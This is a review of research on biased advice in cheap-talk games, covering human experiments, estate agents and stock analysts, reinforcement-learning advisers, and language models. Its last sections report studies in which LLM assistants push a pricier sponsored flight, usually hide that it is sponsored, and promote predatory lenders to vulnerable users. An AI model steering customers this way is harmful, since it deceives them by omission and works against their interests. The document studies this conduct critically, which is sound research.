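| Level 0 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Level 1 | 5, 7, 9, 9, 9 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Level 2 | always 9 | always 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Best response to actual play | 7, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 | 4 | 9 |
| No clear type | | | 8 | 6 |

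Only two players consistently told the truth as advisers. Honesty earned an expected 22.8 points per round, compared with 50.3 for the best strategy. Most of the information came from the level-1 players, who were trying to mislead. They reported the state plus 4, so each low state still produced a different message. A high correlation between states and messages is therefore poor evidence of honesty.

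This model reproduces the correlations well, but only if the players with no clear type act at random half the time and like level 0 the other half. Replacing the random half with level-1 behavior makes the predicted correlations too high. A model in which people have correct beliefs but make mistakes fits about as well, so choices alone don't show how people reason.

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, looked for more direct evidence by tracking advisers' eyes during a similar game. The state was a whole number from 1 to 5, the bias was 0, 1 or 2, and each adviser played 45 rounds. The advisers looked more at their own payoffs than at the listener's. They also concentrated too much on the payoffs for the true state, as if they were not taking the perspective of a listener who didn't know it. An adviser's gaze generally matched the level of reasoning their messages suggested.

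Their pupils also widened more around the time of a larger lie. Pupils widen with both stress and mental effort, so this could indicate guilt or difficulty. Wang and colleagues think difficulty is the more likely cause, because guilt would not obviously produce gaze patterns that match particular levels of reasoning. They calculate that listeners could have earned 16–21% more if they could have used the eye data to infer the state.

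*Cheap Talk Games*, a replication in Taiwan, found similar over-communication in the five-state game, but behavior was closer to equilibrium in a game with three states. This would be expected if mistakes in reasoning were important, since simpler games are easier to work out. A dislike of lying does not by itself predict the change, though a game with fewer states also allows fewer possible lies.

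The two explanations are compatible because, as Lafky, Lai and Lim note, one is about what people want and the other about how they think. Daniel Wood estimated a model that includes both, using an experiment in which advisers could send vague messages. According to Blume, Lai and Lim, he found that each helped explain behavior but limited reasoning mattered more. If that is right, much of the extra information in these experiments would disappear if advisers reasoned better. The die-rolling studies suggest that some honesty would remain.

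### Commitment, evidence and second opinions

Theory predicts that commitment makes advice more informative when advisers can lie, but lets them hold more back when they can only withhold the truth.

Guillaume Fréchette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego tested both predictions. In slides on the experiment, Frechette (2017) reports that both held. Commitment made advice more informative when messages were unverifiable and less informative when they were verifiable. Advisers also revealed more to listeners who needed more convincing.

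Advisers conveyed more information than theory predicted when messages were verifiable but less when they were not, so over-communication is not a general rule. Cai and Wang found the largest excess where theory predicted no communication, because any information conveyed there counted as excess.

Listeners are also less skeptical of silence than disclosure theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that advisers disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Unless listeners got repeated feedback, they assumed the withheld news was better than it was. Requiring true statements therefore protects inexperienced listeners less than the unraveling argument implies.

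Battaglini's method of asking two advisers about different questions has had mixed success. In an experiment by Vespa and Wilson, described by Blume, Lai and Lim, it worked reasonably well when each adviser had no stake in one of the two numbers the listener wanted. When the listener had to combine the numbers to find a question on which an adviser was neutral, advisers exaggerated and the numbers were no longer fully revealed.

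### Telling people about the conflict

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosing a conflict of interest protects listeners. Listeners saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance, then estimated the coins' value with advice from someone who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the listener's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

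Advisers who earned more from high estimates suggested about $20 on average when listeners did not know how the advisers were paid, and about $24 when they did. Listeners who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. They estimated about $18 on average, compared with about $17 for listeners who did not know and about $14 for listeners whose advisers had no conflict of interest.

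Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure led to more exaggeration. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, as in the cheap-talk model. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone they have warned. If so, disclosure weakens the dislike of lying that otherwise limits exaggeration.

Not all studies find this result. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2013) found no significant effect of disclosure in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers turn down the conflict of interest. Advisers were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it, and they then gave better advice. Disclosure may therefore work better by discouraging conflicts than by correcting listeners' beliefs.

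### Estate agents and stock analysts

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know either the true state or the adviser's bias. They can get around this by comparing the advice people give with what those people do for themselves. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson (2008) studied nearly 100,000 home sales in the Chicago area, including about 3,300 sales of estate agents' own homes. The agents' homes sold for about 3.7% more than clients' comparable homes and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer.

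Commissions give agents a reason to prefer a quick sale. Selling a $300,000 home for 3.7% more would bring in an extra $11,100, but an agent who personally keeps 1.5% of the price would earn only about $170 of that for more than a week of extra work.

The price gap depends on how far clients follow the advice as well as on the agent's bias, so it does not measure the bias alone. A biased adviser can sway even a fully rational client on a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to accept an offer, so the gap does not show that clients are naive. Agents may also be more patient than their clients, or own homes that are better in ways the data do not include. Levitt and Syverson find a larger gap where agents have a greater information advantage, which supports the advice explanation.

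Stock recommendations let researchers compare how different listeners respond to the same advice. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, used trade size to separate large investors from small ones. Small investors bought after a "buy" recommendation and didn't react to a "hold", while large investors didn't react to a "buy" and sold after a "hold". Large investors discounted recommendations even more when the analyst's bank had a business relationship with the company.

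This looks like the mix of credulous and rational listeners in the model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani. But the trades don't show what the analysts believed, and an optimistic analyst may simply be wrong.

A court case provided rare evidence of what one analyst believed about the stocks he rated. Wang and colleagues recount that Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch gave no internet stock either of the two lowest of five ratings between 1999 and 2001. He kept a favorable rating on the marketing firm LifeMinders while its share price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, and disparaged the stock in private emails to colleagues. The emails show that he did not believe his own rating, though one case can't show how common this was among analysts.

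## Software advisers that learn from reward

The advisers described so far either worked out how the decision-maker would respond or, like some people in the experiments, disliked lying. A program that learns by reinforcement has no model of the decision-maker and no concept of truth. It tries out messages, records the reward that follows each one and sends those with higher rewards more often, so only reward can make its advice informative.

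### Repeating what pays

The simplest learner keeps a table with one number for each combination of state and message. The number *Q*(ω, *m*) is its estimate of the payoff from sending message *m* in state ω. After each round it moves one entry towards the payoff it has just received:

new *Q*(ω, *m*) = old *Q*(ω, *m*) + α [payoff − old *Q*(ω, *m*)].

The learning rate α sets how far an entry in the table moves toward the latest payoff. Suppose α is 0.1, the laptop assistant's bias is 0.1 and the state is 0.40. The entry for the message "0.60" in this state is −0.04. The assistant sends that message, the customer chooses 0.50 and the assistant's payoff is zero, the best possible. The entry rises to −0.036, and the other entries don't change.

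The program also has to experiment, because otherwise it cannot detect that a message has become more useful. A setting called the temperature controls how much it experiments. A message whose entry is 0.01 higher than another's is about 1.1 times as likely to be sent at a temperature of 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely at 0.001. Programmers usually start with a high temperature and lower it gradually.

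### When both sides learn

Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, gave both players tables of this kind. The state was 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, the adviser had six messages with no initial meaning, and the decision-maker had eleven actions. Neither player remembered earlier rounds except through its table, so neither could threaten to punish a lie. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 bias levels between 0 and 0.5. Play typically settled within a million rounds.

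The indifference conditions from the earlier sections give the best equilibrium for each bias in this game.

| Bias | Groups of states in the best equilibrium | Decision-maker's expected loss | Mutual information as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Every state separate | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0; 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.56 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 0.037 | 0.36 |
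| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0; 0.2 to 1 | 0.067 | 0.25 |
| Above 0.3 | All states together | 0.117 | 0 |

Most simulations ended in an equilibrium, and the messages carried less information as the bias grew. The exceptions clustered around a bias of 0.1, above which exact reports are no longer an equilibrium, and around 0.3, above which no informative equilibrium exists. Even in these cases, a player could have gained very little by changing its strategy.

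Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, the players reached either the best equilibrium or the second best. They tended to reach the second best at biases just below the level where the best one disappears, which Condorelli and Furlan attribute to the adviser becoming nearly indifferent between messages. For example, at a bias of 0.14, an adviser that sees a state of 0 wants an action of 0.14. Its honest message leads to an action of 0, which is 0.14 too low, and the next message up leads to 0.3, which is 0.16 too high. The difference is so small that a noisy learner has little reason to keep the two messages apart.

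The learners did worse at low biases. Exact reporting is an equilibrium for biases up to 0.1, but the learners reached it only when the bias was almost zero. At a bias of about 0.05, they were already using the three groups in the second row of the table. Lowering the temperature more slowly brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

These programs revealed no more than the best equilibrium allows, so they did not over-communicate as people do. If trial-and-error learning alone caused over-communication, the programs should have shown it too.

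The main results held with three or nine states, with spare messages and with other loss functions. Oddly, in the variation where low states were more likely than high ones, the decision-maker did worse than if it had ignored the adviser, and the adviser did better than under babbling. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but suspect this happened because the decision-maker sometimes had several equally good actions to choose from.

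### A listener who always knows the code

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) let only the adviser learn. The decision-maker knows how often the adviser currently sends each message in each state, including its random experiments, and always responds with the posterior mean. Their example is a rental platform that suggests prices to its hosts, who work out what the suggestions mean faster than the software changes their meaning.

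When the bias is zero, babbling does not last. Suppose every message is equally common in every state, so the decision-maker always chooses 0.5. By chance, the adviser starts to send one message slightly more often in state 0.1. The decision-maker responds to that message with an action slightly below 0.5. The adviser now gets more reward for sending the message in low states and less in high ones, so it shifts its use of the message toward low states, and the message becomes more informative.

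Calvano and colleagues prove that any outcome where learning can settle has three features, provided that little experimentation remains:

- each message covers a single unbroken run of states
- the middle state has messages of its own
- neighboring groups of states differ in size by at most one.

The decision-maker learns nothing from a message that the adviser sends only in random experiments, so the decision-maker responds with 0.5. This response is ideal for an adviser that sees 0.5, so the middle state separates.

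The limit on group sizes comes from how the learner handles ties. Suppose one message covers 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and the next covers 0.20 and 0.25. The actions are 0.075 and 0.225, which are equally far from 0.15. This is an equilibrium, but in state 0.15 the learner has equal entries for both messages and sends them equally often. The two actions then shift to about 0.064 and 0.21. The second is now closer to 0.15, so that state moves permanently to the smaller group.

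With 21 states, the least informative arrangement that meets these conditions has groups of one, two, three and four states on each side of the middle. It gives the decision-maker an expected loss of 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 under babbling. Every stable outcome therefore achieves at least 98% of the possible gain, and this minimum rises towards 100% as the grid gets finer.

The adviser achieved between 98.0% and 99.5% of the gain in 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, and between 98.5% and 99.7% in another 1,000 that started from full revelation. None of the 2,000 simulations ended in full revelation, even though both players would have preferred it.

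Early experimentation leads the adviser to group states together instead of reporting each one separately. Suppose the adviser reports the exact state 80% of the time and otherwise picks a message at random. When the decision-maker hears the message for 0.10, it allows for the random messages and chooses 0.18. It chooses 0.10 when it hears the message for 0, so an adviser that sees 0.10 does better to send that message. While experimentation is common, the adviser therefore comes to send the same message for neighboring states near the ends of the scale. These groups are also equilibria when experimentation is rare, so the adviser can keep using them. Calvano and colleagues report that lowering the temperature very slowly to a very low level nearly always produces full revelation.

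### Why a biased adviser's messages keep changing

With 21 states, exact reporting stops being an equilibrium at a bias of 0.025, half the gap between neighboring states. Calvano and colleagues prove that the learner cannot settle in any equilibrium above this threshold.

At a bias of 0.1, for example, one equilibrium groups the states from 0 to 0.30 and those from 0.35 to 1, with actions of 0.15 and 0.675. If the adviser uses only two messages, 19 are spare. In the usual theory, the decision-maker can treat a spare message like one of the other two, so the adviser gains nothing by sending it. A learning adviser, however, occasionally sends every message at random, and the decision-maker therefore responds to a spare one with an action of 0.5. When the state is 0.40, the adviser's ideal action is 0.5, so it soon learns to send a spare message. If it instead spreads each group over several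 messages with the same meaning, chance differences between those messages grow, much as they do under babbling.

In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states stayed grouped while the messages for lower states kept changing. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and each lower state has its own message at first. An adviser that sees 0.10 gets the most reward from an action of 0.20, so it learns to send the message for 0.20. That message now comes from both states, so the decision-maker lowers its response to 0.15. An adviser that sees 0.20 gets the most reward from an action of 0.30, and the response is now even further from that, so it switches to the message for a higher state. The same thing happens throughout the lower part of the scale.

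Eventually advisers rarely send the lowest state's old message. They send it only when experimenting at random, so the decision-maker responds with an action close to 0.5. Advisers that see states near the middle then begin to use it, because advisers that see lower states have copied their previous message. Those that see lower states start to copy the new message too, and the process repeats. Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an escalator.

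This process resembles the earlier cycle, in which the adviser exaggerates and the receiver discounts the advice. An exaggerating adviser can run out of higher figures to report, but the learner always has another message to try, because its messages have no fixed meaning and it can reuse one it has abandoned.

At any moment, the changing code distinguishes the lower states almost completely. Averaged over 1,000 runs, both players did better than in the best equilibrium. They gain together because the adviser's loss still equals the decision-maker's plus *b*². The adviser's informativeness is a by-product of its repeated adjustment to an advantage that disappears as it sends the same message in more states.

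Slow cooling helps an unbiased adviser find full revelation, but it eventually makes the final cycle worse for a biased one. A designer who does not know whether the adviser's payoffs match the user's therefore cannot choose one cooling schedule that is best in both cases.

### Why the two results differ

Two pairs of players had the same payoff formulas, but one pair settled into an equilibrium while the other kept changing its code. The designs differ in several ways.

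| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Learns at the same rate as the adviser | Responds optimally to the current code in every round |
| Experimentation | Fades to nothing | A random message remains possible in about one round in a thousand |
| States | 6 | 21 |
| Result with a bias | Usually an equilibrium | A cycle that is more informative than the best equilibrium |

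It probably matters that the players in Condorelli and Furlan's design eventually stop testing spare messages, because a poor response to one of them can then last forever and sustain the equilibrium. In the other design, some messages remain random, and these give every spare message a meaning, which breaks the equilibrium in the proof.

The decision-maker's learning speed also matters, because the escalator depends on the decision-maker noticing each change in the code at once. Calvano and colleagues show that their results also hold when the decision-maker learns, provided it learns much faster than the adviser. They conjecture that a slower decision-maker would get less information and that communication might even collapse into babbling. Condorelli and Furlan's players learned equally fast and did not babble when informative equilibria existed, but their experimentation also ended. Neither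 study varied these features separately, so their results don't show which was responsible.

### Must a surviving code be an equilibrium?

Garrido-Merchán's (2026) monograph *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* translates between game theory and reinforcement learning. It concludes from Crawford and Sobel's theorem that an informative code that is not an equilibrium "will not survive training, whatever the architecture", and that the bias limits how detailed advice can be under any architecture.

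Condorelli and Furlan's simulations are mostly consistent with this. Their players usually reached an equilibrium, and when the bias was above 0.1, they revealed about as much information as the best or second-best equilibrium allowed.

Calvano and colleagues' results support only part of the claim. They prove that if learning settles on a single code, that code is close to an equilibrium. But when the bias is above the threshold, training does not stay at an equilibrium. It produces a succession of codes, none of them an equilibrium, which together convey more than any equilibrium could. The claimed limit on detail therefore applies only if learning converges. Garrido-Merchán's monograph also provides grounds for this qualification, since it discusses theorems on when learning fails to reach equilibrium.

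A company can also stop training the adviser. If it did so in the middle of a cycle, listeners could learn the code the adviser was using at that point, and the adviser could no longer change the code to exploit what they had learned. The code would last even though it is not an equilibrium. Stopping the training works like the binding reporting rules discussed earlier, but only until the company retrains the adviser.

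### Equilibria that learners cannot hold or find

Some informative equilibria require an adviser to choose between equally good messages with particular probabilities. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, the think tank recommends its favorite reform a third of the time when the other reform is the right one. A learner of the kind Calvano and colleagues study can't maintain such probabilities, because it sends equally good messages equally often. The think tank's payoff also doesn't depend on which reform is good, so if a learner in its place converged, its estimate of each message's payoff would be the same in both states. It would then send the same mixture of messages in both, and the lawmaker would learn nothing.

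By the same reasoning, an assistant that only wants the customer to think highly of both laptops could not keep ranking them honestly, whereas an assistant with the standard bias could, because it strictly prefers the true ranking.

Good equilibria can also be hard to compute. The standard example is easy because states and actions lie on one scale and a short formula gives the cells. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider games with any finite lists of states and actions and any payoffs. Finding some equilibrium is trivial because babbling is always one, but they prove that it is NP-hard to find one whose payoff to the adviser is close to the best possible. A fast method for every such game would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. It is NP-hard even to decide whether any equilibrium gives the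 decision-maker more than babbling does.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a cheap-talk game. The states stand for parts of the puzzle, and the adviser earns the most by grouping them to match a good solution. If the adviser could commit to a reporting rule, the standard method of linear programming would find the best rule quickly. Without commitment, every message must also be the adviser's best choice in each state where it is sent, which makes the search much harder.

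The result concerns only the hardest games. Babichenko and colleagues give fast methods for finding the adviser's best equilibrium when the decision-maker has only two actions or the number of states is fixed. They prove hardness only for getting within about 0.00001 of the best payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a fast method might still come within 1%. Even so, success in the standard example is weak evidence that a learner would find the best equilibrium in a game with many unrelated states and actions.

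### From small tables to large models

Researchers had already studied communication between neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. According to the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), most of this work gave the networks a common goal. Condorelli and Furlan describe the early results with conflicting goals as mostly negative, with the exception of a study by Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) in which networks learned to communicate despite a bias. That study used a game whose states lay on a circle. Nobody had worked out the game's equilibria, so the results could not show whether the networks communicated as well as theory allows.

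Tables make that comparison possible. They also show that a program can learn to exaggerate or to inform without intending to. The speed of learning and the amount of experimentation also affect how much a listener learns, although neither appears in Crawford and Sobel's model.

The size of these effects in large models is harder to infer. Calvano and colleagues ran their simulations for at least ten million rounds, even though a table for 21 states and 21 messages has only 441 entries. The adviser cannot apply what it learns in state 0.40 to state 0.45. It also cannot consider how a listener will interpret a new message, and it keeps no record of past conversations. These simulations therefore cannot show whether a more capable adviser would build trust in order to exploit it, or would find a better code by reasoning.

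The tables also begin with messages that mean nothing, whereas "0.40" already has a meaning for a pretrained language model. Calvano and colleagues gave each message a natural meaning by adding either a small penalty for departing from it or some listeners who took it literally. The patterns of communication stayed much the same, but the adviser tended to adopt the natural vocabulary, which they suggest would make the advice easier for naive listeners to understand. A cycling code would still be risky for anyone who took it literally or learned its meaning too slowly.

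## Language models with a conflict of interest

A language model doesn't need to learn a code during the game, because it has already learned what words and numbers mean from its training text. A researcher can describe the state, the payoffs and the bias in a prompt and see what message the model sends. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did this with the standard example, a number game, in a preprint that draws on 39,569 messages from eight models. The models passed on almost all the information in the prompt. Other researchers gave models a commercial reason to favor one option, such as a sponsored flight or an advertised drug, and many of those models steered customers toward it without saying why.

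### A state and a bias in the prompt

The neutral version of the prompt describes a one-shot communication game in which the model is the sender. It gives the true state to six decimal places, both players' payoff formulas and the value of the bias *b*. The model must reply with one short message and no explanation. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12, and each model received the same 200 random states at every bias.

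The researchers fixed their plan in advance for four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Llama broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages, so they left it out of the pooled results.

A statistical procedure took the place of a listener. It compared messages with true states, estimated the average state behind each message and treated that estimate as the listener's action. The procedure represents a calibrated listener, who has seen many of the model's messages and learned the true state after each one.

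The table shows how much information the messages gave such a listener, measured by mutual information as a share of the maximum. It also shows how much a listener would lose by taking the state to be its true value plus the bias, which is close to what the models reported.

| Bias | Information in the models' messages | Information in the best equilibrium | Loss of a listener who believes ω + *b* | Listener's loss in the best equilibrium |
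|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 0.0016 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 0.0064 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 0.0144 | 0.0352 |

The models' messages became less informative as the bias rose, as Crawford and Sobel predict, but stayed far more informative than in equilibrium. The models announced the state ω plus their bias *b* instead of dividing the scale into intervals. When the state was 0.40 and the bias was 0.04, for example, they typically sent the message "0.44". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the messages were within 0.002 of ω + *b*.

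A model that always added exactly *b* but never reported more than 1 would still score about 0.96 at a bias of 0.12, so the ceiling of 1 explains little of the decline. The score is strict, however, because its bins are 0.05 wide and an error of only 0.01 puts one message in five into the wrong bin. The calibrated listener did very well in squared error. The adviser's median loss at a bias of 0.12 was 0.0163, of which the bias itself accounts for 0.0144. The remaining 0.002 or so is the listener's error, compared with 0.035 in the best equilibrium.

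### What the wording changed

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tried two other wordings. In the first, they told the model to maximize its own payoff. In the second, they told it that it was an advisor and that accurate, honest communication was important, but still stated the biased payoff. They expected the first wording to make messages vaguer, but report that the wording had a negligible effect.

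The honesty wording did not produce true figures either. The 99.5% is calculated across all three wordings, each with the same number of messages, so even if every exception occurred under the honesty wording, at least 98.5% of the messages under that wording added the bias.

It is less clear whether these messages were lies. "0.44" could mean "the state is 0.44", which is false, or "choose 0.44", which is a self-interested recommendation, not a false statement. The second reading is natural because the neutral and honesty prompts both say that the listener will choose an action between 0 and 1. A prompt that made the model complete the sentence "The state is" would remove the ambiguity.

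### Telling the models how many intervals to use

In a further test, the researchers stated in the prompt that the equilibrium divides the scale into intervals and how many there are, but not where the boundaries lie. They then counted the messages that named a correct interval. In a control, they gave a number of intervals two higher than the true maximum. The table gives the range across the four positive biases.

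| Model | Names a correct interval, given the right number | Names a correct interval, given an impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four models without extended reasoning | 0% | 0% |

With the right number of intervals, GPT-5.5 put two boundaries at 0.1803 and 0.5118 for a bias of 0.04, where the exact values are 0.18 and 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, the information in the reasoning models' messages fell to between 0.52 and 0.57, almost exactly the equilibrium level. So some models can produce the equilibrium, but only when a prompt directs them to it.

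The models may be recalling the answer rather than working it out, since the formula for the boundaries is standard and very likely appears in their training data. Asking for an impossible number of intervals was meant to distinguish recall from calculation. At a bias of 0.12, for example, the prompt asked for four intervals when only two fit. A model that calculates the lengths finds that the lowest interval would have a negative length.

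When the prompt gave the wrong number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored it and named an interval from the true equilibrium, most often when that equilibrium had only two or three. GPT-5.5 used the wrong number and sent labels such as "Interval 9". It may therefore have succeeded with the right number either by computing the boundaries or by fitting a familiar pattern to whatever number the prompt supplies.

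### An error that reversed the result

The statistical listener originally took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states. This works for messages such as "0.44", but when the prompt mentioned intervals, the same model might send "Interval 7" in one state and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 in another. The listener then treated 7 and 0.51 as values on the same scale.

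At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the procedure first classed it as an adviser with two intervals and an information score of 0.170. When the researchers decoded labels, intervals and single figures separately, the number of intervals rose to six and the score to 0.540, compared with 0.529 in equilibrium.

Two other parts of the analysis failed. The rule for counting intervals penalized each extra interval so heavily that it could never produce a count above two. An alternative listener, which converted each message into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, could not recover the value of a figure such as "0.0592" and wrongly classified near-full revelation as babbling.

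All three faults made the models look vaguer than they were. They don't affect the percentages in the table of intervals, because the researchers obtained those by checking the text of the messages directly. The claim that the models reveal almost everything depends on a fitted listener, but the raw figures support it, since most of them lie very close to ω + *b*.

### Why the result does not show honesty under temptation

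The title *Truthful AI Advisors* is optimistic, because the models had no reason to be vague. The next table shows how much an adviser with a bias of 0.04 loses by sending different messages.

| What the adviser sends | Adviser's loss if the listener believes the message | Adviser's loss if the listener is calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| The true state | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| The state plus 0.04 | about 0 | 0.0016 |
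| The equilibrium interval | 0.0148 | 0.0148 |

Whether the listener is calibrated or credulous, adding the bias is at least as good for the adviser as telling the truth, because a calibrated listener corrects for the bias and a credulous one acts on it. Reporting intervals is the worst choice with either listener. Naming the number of intervals raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

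The calibrated listener also removes the problem that makes cheap talk coarse, because it adapts to whatever rule the model follows instead of expecting exaggeration and discounting for it in advance. The model is therefore in much the same position as an adviser that can commit to a reporting rule. In the standard example, such an adviser would choose to reveal everything it knows, even if it did not mind lying.

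If anything, the models behaved like the students in Cai and Wang's experiment who reported the state plus 4 in the hope that the listener would believe them. But the similar messages are weak evidence that the models had a similar purpose, because the payoff was only a line in the prompt and the models were not trained or rewarded for reaching it. A model may have treated "your payoff" as an instruction about which number to give. Some may not have understood the game. When the researchers asked the models directly for the two players' ideal actions, the reasoning models answered correctly in 41 of 45 cases, and the others in only 39 of 60.

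As the first table shows, a listener who believed every figure would still lose less than in the best equilibrium at each positive bias, because the models added only *b*. An assistant whose payoff rises with every sale has no comparable incentive to limit its exaggeration.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that the next experiment should reward vague advice. The example of the seller who only wants a sale, from the discussion of commitment, would do this, because a seller who follows a well-chosen rule for saying "buy" sells twice as many laptops to a calibrated customer as one who gives exact figures.

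### Promises that would pay to break

In some games a player clearly gains by sending a false message, but the best-known of these games involve messages about intentions instead of facts. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play four games for ten rounds each. Before every round, each model could send one non-binding sentence to the other.

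One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player earns most in a given round by defecting while the other cooperates. Across the four games, talk raised the share of rounds in which both players chose the cooperative action by 26 to 30 percentage points. A model that used its messages mainly to get the other player to cooperate while it defected would not have produced this increase.

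However, the result is only weak evidence about advice. The main measure was how often a model switched actions from one round to the next, not how often it broke a promise. The models also played repeated rounds without knowing when they would end, so keeping a promise could benefit them later. All four models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

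### A flight that costs twice as much

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, replaced the abstract payoff with a sponsor. They tested 23 models from seven families as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is not normally visible to customers, included a suggestion, not an order, to give priority to certain airlines. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model could choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

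Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok-4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, Qwen-3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it 64% of the time to customers whose messages suggested a well-paid job and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. When models reasoned before answering, the rate for well-off customers rose by about 17 percentage points, while the change for poor customers was not clearly different from zero.

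These rates may reflect obedience more than weak concern for the customer. Wu and colleagues argue that a model that declines a mere suggestion is acting on its own default rather than failing to follow instructions. But a model that goes along with the suggestion may be complying as it would with any reasonable request from an operator.

Another of their tests bears on this. It told the model the commission rate (1%, 10% or 20%) and how much money the customer had. If the cheap flight costs *c*ₙ, the sponsored one *c*ₛ, the customer has wealth *w* and the commission rate is *r*, their formula for the log-odds of a sponsored recommendation is

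α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ.

Here α is the model's baseline tendency, β its sensitivity to what the extra cost means for the customer, and γ its sensitivity to the company's commission. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but their response to the commission was less consistent. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, a higher commission is a larger bias, so it should matter. Its small effect suggests that the models reacted more to the request itself than to the commission. The comparison is imperfect, though, because models that already recommended the sponsored flight nearly every time had little room to do so more often.

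Even when the customer could afford only the cheap flight, the models recommended the expensive one in 21% of cases on average.

### How far the prompt controls the bias

Wu and colleagues reworded the sponsorship instruction in two ways without changing its meaning. Neither version changed the average rate by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.90 and p = 0.66). This makes it less likely that the main result depends on the original wording, although the rates for individual models could still have changed in opposite directions.

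Changing the meaning of the instructions had large effects, but not always the intended ones. Most models recommended the sponsored flight less often when told to act only in the customer's interest, but many still recommended it sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often under almost all of these instructions, and often more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking recommended it much less often whichever side the prompt favored. An operator therefore can't be sure of getting the balance it describes in a prompt.

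### True statements with something missing

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative in at least some cases. Grok-4.1 Fast did so every time, and GPT-5.1 in 81–94% of cases, depending on the customer and whether the model reasoned first.

Wu and colleagues found that the models misled customers by omission, but found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. On average, 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight did not say that it was sponsored, and 21% did not give its price. The models that hid the price were mostly older or weaker ones, but hiding the sponsorship was common among the leading models too. Claude 4.5 Opus never hid the price and almost never praised the sponsored flight above the one the customer wanted, but it left out the sponsorship in at least 95%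 of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

A model may have omitted the sponsorship because nobody asked about it, so the figures don't show that it intended to deceive. Either way, the customer doesn't learn of the adviser's bias, which is the one fact they need to discount the advice. A check for false statements would not reveal the omission.

When the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended it to 71% of the users for whom it was relevant.

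### Asking for a table first

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test with ten open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the only two of Wu and colleagues' 23 models that they could still access. Their main findings matched those of the original study. Both OpenAI models also promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials.

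When the customer asked the assistant to provide a neutral comparison table first, in a request of about thirty tokens (roughly, short words or parts of words), sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for the OpenAI ones.

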